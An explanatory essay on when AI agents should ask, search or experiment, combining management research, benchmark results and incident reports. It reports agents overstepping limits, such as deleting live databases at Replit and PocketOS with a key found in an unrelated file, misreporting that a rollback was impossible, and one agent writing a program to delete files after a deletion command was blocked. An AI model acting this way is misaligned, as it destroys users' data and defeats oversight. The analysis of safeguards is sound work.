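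None of these tests included a person to ask, but developers could give an agent similar estimates to help it decide when to ask. For example, they could record how often the answers to questions about customer records are in the policy folder and how long managers take to reply, and put both figures in the agent's instructions.

### What can't an agent look up?

The calculation above assumes that every answer the agent finds is right. Suppose instead that a tenth of them are out of date, that the agent can't tell which, and that acting on one wastes 60 minutes. With a 50% chance of finding an answer, this adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 60 = 3 minutes to the average time. Searching first then takes 6.5 minutes, which is longer than asking. It saves time only if fewer than one in 20 of the answers found are wrong.

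Company documents may well be less reliable than that. Joel Spolsky, Stack Overflow's other co-founder, complains in *Announcing Stack Overflow for Teams* (Joel on Software) that little of a programming team's knowledge gets into its wiki, and that what does get in isn't updated. Spolsky was launching a competing product, but the complaint will be familiar to most people who have used an office wiki.

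Even accurate documents often don't show what the user wants now, only what people did or decided in the past. A policy written before the company sold annual subscriptions might require staff to archive any account with no login for six months. A manager who asks for old accounts to be cleaned up today may never have read that policy, and would not want it applied to customers who have paid until December.

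The agent should therefore treat what it finds as evidence about what the user wants. In the previous section's example, it was 80% sure that "old" meant "closed" and needed to be about 92% sure before guessing. A three-year-old policy that defines "old" as "closed" might raise its confidence to 90%. That still isn't enough, so it should ask.

### What should the question report?

Even if the agent still has to ask, searching first can make the question easier to answer. Instead of "Which accounts count as old?", the agent could write, "The 2023 policy says to archive closed accounts, but last year's archive also includes 340 accounts that nobody had used for 12 months. Should I include unused accounts this time?" The manager can answer in a word, or point out that the policy has changed.

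This follows Raymond and Moen's advice to report what a search turned up, though for a different reason. On a forum, people report their searches partly to show that they've made an effort and deserve help. An agent doesn't need to show its user that, so it can leave out the 14 folders that contained nothing useful. It should give the source and date of anything it relies on and mention any conflict between sources. It should name a likely place it couldn't open, such as the billing folder, because the manager may know the answer is there.

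Raymond and Moen also ask people to post a short note after solving a problem, so that others can find the solution. An agent could similarly save the manager's answer with the date and the task it applied to. The next agent to search the policy folder would then find a recent answer and could tell whether the manager meant it as a general rule or only for this clean-up.

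## Should an agent try an action to see what happens?

A new employee who can't reach the manager or find a written policy can archive a few accounts and see whether anyone objects. This is often a sensible way for a person to learn a rule. Agents can try things too, but several have deleted live databases by doing something they had wrongly treated as safe. An agent should therefore experiment freely only after checking that it can't do harm.

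### How newcomers test limits

Archiving a few accounts to see who objects is testing limits, one of the tactics in Miller and Jablin's model. Harrison describes two versions. In "Garfinkeling", newcomers deliberately break a rule to find out how much it matters to established staff. The name refers to Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist whose students broke everyday social rules to reveal what people took for granted. In the milder version, newcomers depart slightly from a guideline, which helps them work out where they stand with colleagues and what the organisation will accept.

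Harrison's example is a contestant who undercooks the risotto on purpose to see how Gordon Ramsay, the head chef, reacts. Similarly, an office worker might hand in a report an hour late to see whether anyone mentions it. If nobody does, the deadline was probably flexible. Asking the manager might not have revealed this, because managers usually say yes when asked whether a deadline matters.

Trying an action to see what happens works for people mainly because one newcomer can do only limited damage and somebody nearby usually reacts. Colleagues also expect newcomers to make mistakes. They presumably forgive these mistakes, though the studies of newcomers' tactics didn't measure this. Colleagues would probably be less forgiving if they knew a mistake was deliberate.

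Employers can also make trials safe. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online teaching community DataTalks.Club, recalls learning to run servers from a busy colleague. The colleague told him to practise on his own computer first, then gave him access to the staging environment, where breaking something was "no big deal". When Grigorev got something working, the colleague moved it to the live system. This let Grigorev make plenty of mistakes while taking very little of his colleague's time.

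### Do the same conditions hold for an agent?

An agent can do a lot of damage before anyone reacts. A newcomer who archives accounts by hand might finish ten before a colleague notices. PocketOS lost its live database to an agent in nine seconds, according to founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, so fast that watching the screen wouldn't have helped much. Nobody has independently verified that story.

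The agent may also get no reaction. A colleague might frown or ask what the newcomer is doing, but software usually accepts any valid command from a program with the right access. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database, handled the agent's request like one from any other program. The command succeeded because the agent had the right access, so its success didn't show that anyone wanted the database deleted.

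People don't always notice mistakes right away either. Cross reports that William Baude, a law professor, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes and came back from lunch to find his current syllabus and a year of other notes gone. He recovered them from Dropbox. A customer who pays every January may not complain about a wrongly archived account until then. An agent that archives ten accounts and hears nothing for an hour has learned almost nothing about whether it chose the right ones.

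Forgiveness matters less for an agent, since it protects a newcomer's standing but doesn't restore lost records. People probably also forgive newcomers because they expect them to learn from the mistake. An agent that keeps no notes between sessions may make the same mistake next week.

Copies of the same agent can also make the same wrong guess at many companies. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software, and its count doesn't measure how common such damage is, because nobody knows how many similar tasks went well. But it shows that the problem affects more than a few unlucky users.

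Trying an action can be the best way to answer a technical question, such as whether a query runs. It is much less useful for finding out what the manager wants, because a query can run without errors and still select the wrong customers.

### What happened when agents acted on a wrong assumption?

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. SFist (2025) reports that he had declared a code freeze, a ban on any changes, and had told the agent to show him all proposed changes first. The agent deleted the live database anyway.

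Lemkin's wishes were clear, so the agent didn't need to ask what he wanted. It's less clear what the agent assumed. Tom's Hardware quotes its later explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking", but a language model's explanation of its mistake can be plausible without being accurate. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the agent was working in development and deleted data from the live database, so it may have treated the two as separate when they weren't. Showing Lemkin the change first would have taken perhaps a minute of his time.

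The agent then told Lemkin that it was impossible to restore the database. That was wrong too, and the rollback worked.

At PocketOS in April 2026, the agent was working in the staging environment when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. It looked for a key that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete databases.

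The agent didn't know whether the deletion would affect only staging. It wrote afterwards that it had guessed it would, without checking, and that it should have asked Crane or found a harmless fix. Crane might have answered a message about the mismatched login details in a few minutes. Instead, he spent all of Saturday helping car-rental firms piece together their bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab.

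Asking permission doesn't help if the user has made the same wrong assumption as the agent. Early in 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a second project on a new laptop. He managed his servers and databases with Terraform, a program that keeps a "state" file listing everything it controls. That file was still on his old computer, so Terraform started creating a hundred new items when he expected five or six. Grigorev stopped it and had Claude delete the new items, telling it to show him a list first and not to touch the live system.

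Grigorev then copied over the old state file, and Claude unpacked it into its working folder. Terraform's list now covered the live system. Claude suggested deleting everything on the list with one command instead of one item at a time, and Grigorev agreed because he thought the list still contained only the new items. The command deleted a database with years of course data (Fortune, 2026), along with its backups. Amazon, which hosted the database, had kept a copy that Grigorev didn't know about, and took 24 hours to make it available to him.

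Claude had asked, but without listing what the command would delete. An up-to-date list would have included the live database and taken a minute or two to read. Grigorev blames himself rather than Claude, partly because he had ignored its earlier advice to keep the two projects separate.

### Which trials are harmless?

An agent can try many things without putting real data at risk. It can run a read-only query, do a dry run (which shows what a command would change without changing it), work on a test copy, or make a change that it can roll back. With the customer records, the agent could list the accounts that each meaning of "old" would cover. If the two lists are identical, it doesn't need to ask which one the manager meant.

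Reading is the safest option, particularly if the agent's tool can't do anything else. *Operate with confidence* (Eubank, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool from Supabase, a database company. The tool lets agents run read-only queries on a live project's logs, so an agent doesn't have to judge whether a query might change the logs.

Other supposedly harmless trials can go wrong. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, retells a developer's account of losing a website's database that July. Claude Opus 5 ran a command that compares versions of a database's structure. The command sounds read-only, but it wipes a scratch database and rebuilds the structure there, and Claude had given it the live database for this.

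The command wiped all 22 tables, including users and reviews. The developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site. The developer could have answered a question such as "Do you have an empty database I can use?" in seconds. But the agent would have needed to know or look up what the command did with the scratch database to think of asking.

Test copies can also turn out to be connected to the original. In the case of the 48,000 files, the developer had told the agent to change only the copy. According to Cross, the copy contained a Windows directory junction, a link that makes a folder appear in a second place, and the agent followed it to the real files. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a similar failure, in which a test of safety measures deleted the developer's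 real files.

It is also easy to misjudge whether a change can be undone. Until April 2026, Railway's customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but the same deletion was permanent if made through its API, the interface that programs use. A Railway employee explained this to a customer in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread about a volume that disappeared 11 days before PocketOS's did. Someone who had undone a deletion on the website could easily have assumed that the API worked the same way.

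An agent should test an undo before relying on it, for example by archiving and restoring one test account. Even a working undo may not reverse everything. If archiving an account sends the customer a farewell email, restoring the account won't unsend it. An attempted undo can also make things worse. In August 2026, an agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to reverse an earlier error, according to *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* (Tom's Hardware).

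### What do developers recommend?

Telling the agent to be careful is the simplest precaution, but it can fail. The agent at PocketOS had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands on the company's code unless the user explicitly requested them. It quoted these instructions after deleting the database. Crane concludes that written rules are only advice to the model, and that the service receiving a destructive command should require a confirmation the agent can't give by itself. He suggests making someone type the volume's name, which an agent could easily do, or sending a text message to the user's phone, which would be harder for it to get around.

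Antipov's article likewise recommends confirmation before any command that deletes data or changes a database's structure, along with a preview of the changes. It also recommends giving agents read-only access by default and a separate database for tests.

Confirmation still depends on the user noticing the problem. Grigorev approved the command that deleted his database, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment didn't refuse a clearly dangerous one. Railway now relies more on delay and keeps everything that programs delete through its API for 48 hours. This is probably a better safeguard, since a missing database is much easier to notice than a mistake in a command. But it won't help the customer who pays in January unless someone notices sooner.

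Railway also collects changes to a project for users to review before they take effect. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's own agent does this with all destructive changes. Yet one customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that they lost a database and its storage after asking the agent to analyse a connection error. The review step may not have been in place yet, or the customer may have approved the changes without realising what they would delete.

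The strongest protection is to keep the agent away from live data. Fortune (2025) reports that after the deletion of Lemkin's database, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones and added a planning-only mode. Grigorev thinks keeping agents away from live data is safer than blocking particular commands. He told Rootly about a post he had seen in which a coding agent, blocked from running a deletion command, wrote a program that deleted the files instead.

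Even so, Grigorev kept both of his projects in one Amazon account, because he thought separate accounts would be too much work for one person. He turned on deletion protection and now stores a nightly backup somewhere that Terraform can't delete it. That seems a reasonable compromise for a small project, since he can tolerate some downtime if he is sure of getting the data back.

### When should the agent go ahead?

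The decision depends on whether the agent can undo the action and whether the user has authorised it. The table combines the two.

| Can the agent undo it? | The user asked for this action | The user didn't mention it, but it seems useful | The user ruled it out, or it affects someone else's property |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action changes nothing | Go ahead | Go ahead | Ask for access first |
| Yes, and the agent has tested the undo | Go ahead and report the change | Try it on a few cases and report them | Ask first |
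| No, or the agent isn't sure | Show exactly what will change and wait for approval | Ask first | Leave it alone and tell the user about the problem |

The agent at PocketOS should have asked, because Crane hadn't mentioned deleting anything and the agent hadn't checked whether it could undo the deletion. Finding a key that gave it access didn't mean it had permission. Grigorev did authorise the deletion, but Claude should first have shown him what it would remove. Lemkin had ruled out any changes at all, so Replit's agent should have left the database alone.

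An agent that isn't sure it can undo an action should assume it can't, because by the break-even rule even a small chance of a large, permanent loss can justify asking first.

An agent using the table can still make a mistake by putting an action in the wrong row. Claude presumably thought the command in Antipov's account changed nothing. Before running an unfamiliar command on a live system, the agent should read what the command does, including to any temporary files or databases the command needs.

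### When is a draft better than a question?

Sometimes the best way to find out what a user wants is to make something and show it to them. Huang and colleagues pointed out that people often notice what they left out of a request only when they see the result. A manager who has never thought about what "old" means may struggle to define it when asked, but will probably object at once if a good customer is on the list.

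A draft is safe only if it has no effect until the user approves it. An agent can draft a list of accounts to archive, but moving those accounts and offering to move them back is a trial on real data. It can also write an email to customers without sending it, or propose a change to a program without installing it.

Drafts suit agents better than employees in one respect, because an employee may lose a day on a wrong draft, while an agent may need only a few minutes and can often prepare two versions. But the user still has to read them, and a manager who already knows the rule can answer "closed or unused?" in a few seconds. A question is therefore better when the user probably knows the answer, and a draft is better when they are more likely to recognise what they want than to describe it.

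The draft should also make the choice easy to see. If the agent shows the manager a list of 4,000 accounts, the manager may glance at the first page and approve it. If 3,400 of them are both closed and unused, the agent can give that number and show a few of the other 600, such as the customer who pays every January. This takes less time to read and makes the manager more likely to notice the problem. The agent also shouldn't treat silence as approval, because the manager may not have opened the file yet.

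## Who should answer, and what changes when asking becomes cheap?

When an agent can't safely guess, look up the answer or try something out, someone has to answer its question. A manager who can easily answer one agent's questions may not have time to answer those of 30, so it matters which questions reach the manager. Companies faced this problem long before AI because their experts also had limited time, and economists have a fairly simple model of how companies handle it.

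### How does a knowledge hierarchy work?

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano set out a model of the knowledge hierarchy, in which workers solve the common problems themselves and pass the rare ones up to a helper who specialises in them. The helper stays free of routine work, and the workers don't have to learn things they would rarely use. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) quotes Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, who wrote in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

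Suppose workers can solve a share *F* of the problems they meet and ask about the rest. Each question takes *h* of a helper's time, where 1 is the time a worker spends on one problem. While each of *n* workers deals with one problem, their questions take up *n* × *h* × (1 − *F*) of the helper's time. A fully occupied helper can therefore serve this many workers:

*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *F*))

If *h* is 0.1 and workers solve 80% of their problems, one helper can serve 50 of them. If they solve only 60%, they ask twice as often and the helper can serve 25. Ide and Talamàs assume that a question takes the same amount of a helper's time whether or not the helper knows the answer, so asking someone who doesn't know wastes that person's time.

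In this model, a question burdens only the helper. Workers never feel embarrassed about asking or spend half an hour looking for the manager. The model therefore describes newcomers poorly but AI agents quite well.

### What happens when asking or learning gets cheaper?

How much should workers learn, and how much should they leave to the helper? Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, work this out with a simplified version of the model. Workers learn the most common kinds of problem first. They should stop when the next kind would be as expensive to learn as to ask about:

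*a* = *h* × *f* × *w*

Here *a* is the cost of learning one more kind of problem, *f* is how often it comes up, and *w* is what the helper's time costs the company.

For example, suppose a new employee will meet a certain billing error ten times. Explaining the fix would take the manager 6 minutes each time, or 60 minutes in all, while learning to fix it would take the employee 40 minutes. If their time is equally valuable, the employee should learn to fix it.

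If a chat program then cuts each explanation to 3 minutes, asking takes 30 minutes in all, so the employee should ask every time. But if a good handbook also cuts the learning time to 20 minutes, the employee should learn instead. Workers learn less and ask more when communication gets easier, but they ask less and decide more for themselves when knowledge is easier to access.

Bloom and colleagues illustrate the difference with ambassadors and nurses. Ambassadors once made decisions about war and peace because they couldn't consult their governments in time. Now they can, so they decide much less. Nurses, by contrast, can now look up enough to diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor.

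Easier access to knowledge also lets each helper serve more workers, because the workers ask less. Easier communication could raise or lower that number. Suppose *h* falls from 0.1 to 0.05, so each answer takes half as long. If workers respond by solving 70% of their problems themselves instead of 80%, the helper can serve 67 workers instead of 50. If they solve only 50%, the helper can serve just 40.

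Hierarchies also have a drawback for the less skilled workers at the bottom. In *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006) show that these workers learn and earn relatively less than they would working alone, which widens the gaps between people of different skill.

### Do real firms behave this way?

Bloom and colleagues tested the model on about 950 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006, interviewers phoned plant managers and asked what they could decide without head office, what their workers could decide, and how many people reported to them directly. The researchers matched the answers to records of the technology each firm used.

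The study covers three technologies. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software combines a company's data on stock, orders and finance in one system, so plant managers can find information more easily. Computer-aided design and manufacturing software (CAD/CAM) helps production workers solve problems themselves. Intranets make it easier for a firm's sites to communicate.

The table compares firms that had a technology throughout with otherwise similar firms that never had it. Workers count as having autonomy if they mostly set their own pace and divide up the tasks. They did so in only 8% of firms.

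| Technology | What it makes cheaper | Plant manager's autonomy | Workers with autonomy | People reporting to the plant manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | Managers' access to information | 0.19 standard deviations higher | Not in the main test | Not in the main test |
| CAD/CAM | Workers' access to information | Not in the main test | 10 percentage points more | 28% more |
| Intranet | Communication | 0.19 standard deviations lower | 4 points fewer, could be chance | 2% fewer, could be chance |

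The results for plant managers are the most convincing because the two technologies are associated with opposite changes in how much freedom those managers have. If the technologies affected managers mainly by helping plants coordinate with each other, both should have given plant managers more freedom.

The effects are modest, though. Bloom and colleagues calculate that a 60% increase in ERP use, roughly the gap in computing investment between Europe and the United States, would raise plant managers' autonomy by 0.04 standard deviations. They call this substantial because the share of graduates would have to rise by 38% to have the same effect. But the comparison could also mean that neither ERP nor the share of graduates makes much difference to autonomy. The CAD/CAM results depend on very few firms, as average use was 3%.

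Firms may also choose software that suits the way they already make decisions. To check this, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the ERP supplier SAP is based. Nearby firms were more likely to have ERP, probably for reasons unrelated to how much they trusted their plant managers. This method gave an effect about ten times as large, but it used only 161 firms, so it is better evidence for the effect's direction than for its size.

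Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, found that the earnings and organisation of US lawyers were also generally consistent with the model. They used the model to estimate that hierarchies raise the industry's output by at least 30%, so that estimate depends on the model being accurate.

### What if AI is the worker, or the helper?

Ide and Talamàs added AI to the hierarchy. In their theory, all AI agents have the same knowledge, and computing power is so plentiful that people's time is the limit whenever people and agents work together. The effects of AI depend on whether it knows as much as a typical worker or a typical helper.

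If an AI agent knows as much as a human worker, firms use it for routine work. The most knowledgeable human helpers switch to helping the AI agents, and some of the better human workers become helpers. The remaining workers then have helpers who know less, so they solve fewer problems. Ide and Talamàs cite a report that junior analysts in investment banks have become more distant from senior partners as AI takes over tasks that used to involve them, but this evidence is only anecdotal.

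If the AI knows as much as a helper, the least knowledgeable workers ask it instead of a person. People who were only just good enough to be helpers go back to routine work. The remaining helpers can each serve more workers, because the workers who still ask them know more.

Under the paper's main assumptions, the most knowledgeable people gain in both cases. The least knowledgeable gain only if the AI is good enough. They do best when it can give advice but can't do the work itself, because it then helps them without competing with them. Total output is lower in that case because some computing power sits idle.

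To decide where an agent should send a question, it helps to compare how many of the problems the asker can't solve each possible helper can. Suppose a worker can solve 75% of problems, an AI helper 80% and a human expert 95%, and each can solve every problem the one before can. Out of every 100 problems, the worker can't solve 25. The AI can solve 5 of those and the expert 20. If the worker can ask only once, the expert may be the better choice even if the AI is free.

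These AI agents always know when they have failed to solve a problem, so they can pass it on. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that AI sometimes gives wrong answers that look right, so people have to spend time checking its answers. People can only check answers in areas they know about. When AI takes over workers' tasks, firms should therefore hire fewer but more knowledgeable juniors.

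In this version, the number of workers per expert first falls as AI improves, and rises only later. This result is theoretical, and nobody has tested it on firms. But it is a good reason for a company not to cut its experts as soon as it starts using agents, because the company may soon need them to answer questions and catch mistakes.

### How many agents can one person answer?

An agent can send a question with almost no effort, but that doesn't make *h* small, because *h* is the answerer's time. Suppose a supervisor has 400 minutes a day to answer questions and each takes 5 minutes, which allows for 80 questions. If each agent does 40 tasks a day and asks a question on 10% of them, it asks four questions, so the supervisor can serve 20 agents. At 5%, the supervisor can serve 40.

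The practical limit is below twenty agents, because twenty would keep the supervisor busy every minute and a backlog would never clear. In the simplest textbook queue, where questions arrive at random and some answers take longer than others, the average wait would be about 45 minutes with 18 agents and about 5 minutes with ten.

The supervisor also has to check finished work. If this takes one minute per task, each agent needs 40 minutes of checking a day as well as 20 minutes of answers, and the supervisor can manage six agents. Halving the number of questions raises that to only eight. A developer who focuses on reducing questions may therefore be addressing the smaller part of the problem, particularly if agents that ask less make more mistakes for the supervisor to find.

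*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that companies need to find out how many agents one expert can supervise before getting too tired or missing too many mistakes. The number will vary with the goal and the field. An expert can probably supervise more agents that sort photographs than agents that change customer records.

Agents have a large advantage over employees because they can share what they learn, so quick answers are no reason for them to keep asking the same question. In the billing error example, each answer takes 3 minutes and learning the fix takes 40. Twenty new employees would need 800 minutes to learn it separately, while asking ten times each would take 600 minutes of the manager's time, so they should ask. But if the manager spends 40 minutes writing the rule down where 20 agents can read it, none of them needs to ask again.

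Agents may also crowd out human newcomers. A new employee who is afraid of being a nuisance will wait until the manager looks free. Agents won't wait, and with 18 of them asking questions, the manager will rarely look free. A company that wants its new employees to learn should probably reserve part of the manager's day for their questions, or limit how many questions agents can send at once.

### Which questions can go to another model?

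A company can save its supervisors' time by having agents ask another AI system first. Researchers have mostly tested this idea with cascades, in which a cheap language model answers what it can and passes harder questions to a more expensive one.

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, added a person at the top. A small model answers the question, and the system estimates how likely the answer is to be right. If the estimate is too low, a larger model tries. If the system is too uncertain about its estimate at either stage, it sends the question to a human expert. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

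P(error that no person sees) + *λ*<sub>c</sub> × (computing cost) + *λ*<sub>a</sub> × P(asking a person)

Each of the two weights sets how much the system tries to save one resource. Raising *λ*<sub>a</sub> makes it save more of people's time, so it asks them less often and makes more mistakes by itself. On general and medical questions, the cascade was usually more accurate than a single model, and it reduced computing costs. The main tests used very small Llama models, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current agents.

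More levels of escalation don't necessarily help. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades built from a pool of eight models on mathematics, programming and factual questions. Using two models instead of the best single one for the same budget raised accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points. Allowing more than two gave no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

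The likely reason is that models tend to find the same questions hard, so when one model's confidence is low, the next model will often get the question wrong too. Bouchard tested this with simulated confidence scores. A third model helped on four of the five sets of questions when the scores were accurate and reflected only whether the current model was right, but the benefit didn't last when the scores also reflected difficulty that the models shared. An agent that has already consulted one stronger model should therefore usually ask a person next rather than a third model.

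A model also has to decide when to pass a question on. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to make this decision using the same break-even rule that applies to asking a user, but with the burden of escalating in place of the burden of asking.

After training, the model made the right choice in virtually every case when it was told how accurate its predictions were, including on film-rating data held out of training. Without that information, it made up an accuracy figure and chose correctly only about 84% of the time. The arithmetic is evidently easy to teach, but finding out how often the model is wrong is harder.

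Routing some questions to a stronger model could still help the supervisor who can answer 80 a day. Suppose half of each agent's four daily questions are technical, and the stronger model can settle 80% of those. Each agent then sends the supervisor 2.4 questions a day instead of 4, so the supervisor can serve 33 agents instead of 20, ignoring any time spent checking. But the remaining questions are probably harder. If they take 8 minutes each on average, the supervisor can answer only 50 a day and can again serve only 20 agents.

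### What can only a person decide?

Fanconi and van der Schaar assume that every answer is either right or wrong, and Bouchard's test questions also have known answers. That fits a question like "Does this query select closed accounts?", but "Should we archive unused accounts too?" may not have an answer until the manager chooses one.

A stronger model can predict what the manager would choose, and its prediction may be valuable evidence if it has access to the manager's earlier decisions and the agent doesn't. But it can't learn a preference the manager has never expressed just by being more capable. Bloom and colleagues, like Ide and Talamàs, assume that the helper knows everything the worker knows and more. When the question is about what the manager wants, the helper in that sense is the manager, even if the model knows far more about databases.

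Permission is different again, because the manager has to give it. Even if a model is 99% sure the manager would approve, the manager hasn't approved yet. The manager may know something that isn't in any file, such as that a customer called that morning wanting to come back. The manager also has to answer for the result. If one agent could get permission from another, it could keep asking until one agreed, so the limit would protect nobody.

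But people can delegate permission in advance. The manager could let a checking agent approve any request to archive fewer than 100 closed accounts, if somebody has tested restoring them. The agent would then only confirm that a request meets those conditions, and send every other request to the manager.

The table applies this to questions that might come up while an agent is archiving the customer records.

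| Question | Whom to ask first | When a person has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why does this query take so long? | A stronger model | If the model can't find the cause, ask a database engineer |
| Which billing code means "closed"? | An agent with access to the billing system | If the records conflict, ask the billing team |
| Do unused accounts count as old? | The manager | Always, unless the manager has already set a rule |
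| May I archive these 4,000 accounts? | Whoever is responsible for the records | Always, unless that person has delegated the decision |

Sometimes the right person to answer an agent's question is someone other than its user or the user's boss. Bloom and colleagues point out that hierarchies make sense when it is hard to match problems with the people who can solve them. When matching is easy, people go straight to a specialist, as they do when they call an electrician. A company could help agents find the right specialist by keeping a list of who decides what. If the billing team isn't on the list, the agent can ask the user, "Who decides which billing codes count as closed?" Most users can answer that more reliably than they could explain the codes.

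## How well do current agents judge when to ask?

Agents complete far more tasks when they can ask about missing facts, but they still overlook many of the facts they need and ask about others that make no difference. Most of the evidence comes from tests with simulated users, which can be more helpful than real people, so some of the results are probably too optimistic.

### How do the tests work?

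In ordinary use, it is hard to tell whether an agent should have asked something, because nobody has a list of what the instructions left out. Researchers therefore take a task that agents can complete and remove a fact from it, such as the cut-off date for archiving closed accounts. In some runs the agent has nobody to ask, and in others it can ask a simulated user who knows the date.

Suppose agents succeed 90% of the time with full instructions, 40% when the instructions leave out a date, and 70% when they can ask for the missing date. Asking then recovers 30 of the 50 percentage points lost. In the remaining failures, the agent may not have asked, may have asked the wrong question, or may have misused the answer.

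The LHAW test, which Pu and colleagues released in February 2026, contains 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three existing benchmarks. In MCP-Atlas, agents use tools from many services. In TheAgentCompany, they do office work in a simulated software company, and in SWE-Bench Pro, they repair real software. The simulated user can see the full instructions and a list of what is missing.

Pu and colleagues made the test easier than ordinary work by warning the agents that the task "may be missing critical information" and telling them to ask for any missing details. Without that warning, an agent would first have to suspect that something was missing.

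### How much did asking help?

The table gives results for two of the three benchmarks. A task counts as a success if any of three attempts succeeds, so a user who runs an agent once should expect a lower success rate.

| Model | MCP-Atlas: runs with a question | MCP-Atlas: success without and with asking | SWE-Bench Pro: runs with a question | SWE-Bench Pro: success without and with asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
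| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47%, 78% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46%, 72% | 12% | 69%, 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |

Claude Opus 4.5 solved all 100 MCP-Atlas tasks with full instructions, but 53 fewer when a fact was missing. Asking questions let it solve 31 of those 53. Agents in earlier trials had always failed 28 of the 31 without the missing fact, so these are the kind of task where questions should help most.

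On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked about two and a half times as many questions, so it gained less per question. Its readiness to ask helped on SWE-Bench Pro, where it gained 22 points. The models that seldom asked gained at most 4 points there, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

An agent that asks few questions may be good at working things out. On the 31 SWE-Bench Pro tasks with the most serious gaps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% without asking, while GPT-5.2 solved none. But when both could ask, GPT-5.2 solved 71% and Sonnet 48%, so Sonnet probably should have asked more often.

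### Do agents ask less when the user is busy?

Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent takes the user's time into account. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different notes about the user and ran it 300 times on MCP-Atlas with each note. The table shows how many questions the agent asked and how much asking raised the share of each task it completed, on average.

| What the agent knew about the user | Questions | Gain from asking |
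|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Very busy with important work | 124 | 16.7 points |

The agent asked less than half as many questions when the user was busy as when the user was waiting to answer. It also asked more when it needed the answer more. It averaged 0.99 questions per run when the user was waiting and an essential fact was missing, and 0.22 when the user was busy and the agent could infer the fact.

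This is encouraging, but the agent probably asked the busy user too few questions. Compared with no note, the busy note led the agent to ask 62 fewer questions and lowered the gain by 6.6 points. Over 300 runs, that loss is as much work as 20 complete tasks, or about one task for every three questions not asked. If answering a question takes five minutes, most people would gladly spend 15 minutes to get a whole task done.

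With the attentive note, the agent asked 80 more questions than with no note, and its score rose 2.3 points, or about seven tasks. That is nearly 12 questions, or an hour of the user's time, for each additional task, a much worse trade-off. The small gain could also be due to chance.

Besides describing the user, the busy note included instructions to interrupt only if guessing would lead to a factual error, and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can follow an instruction to ask less, but not that it would work out how much less to ask from knowing only that the user is in a meeting.

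### What is wrong with the questions?

Pu and colleagues used a language model to look for faults in the runs where agents asked something, so the exact percentages are rough. Still, some faults were clearly much more common than others.

The most common fault was poor wording, mainly combining several questions into one. It appeared in 45% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 97% (GPT-5.2) of these runs. This is less serious than it sounds, because combining questions also spares the user some interruptions. But the user may answer the first question and overlook the others, which a short numbered list would help prevent.

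Asking about the wrong thing is a bigger problem. In an average of 41% of runs with questions, the agent missed an essential gap, focused on a less important one, or asked about something it could have looked up. The rate ranged from 35% to 47% depending on the model. Among failed runs with questions, the average was 58%.

GPT-5.2 asked too many questions in 38% of these runs and too few in 21%. An agent can make both mistakes on the same task, for instance by asking what to call the archive folder but not which customers to put in it. No model asked too late in more than 4% of its runs.

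### Do newer models ask better questions?

Newer models have since replaced all five models tested in LHAW. Tests of the newer models use different tasks, so the scores don't directly show how much agents have improved, but the tests still reveal similar problems.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on real Upwork freelance jobs worth at least $4,000 each. An agent decides how long to question a simulated client, then builds the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks without asking anything, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when given the complete requirements at the start. Asking therefore closed about three fifths of the gap caused by the missing requirements.

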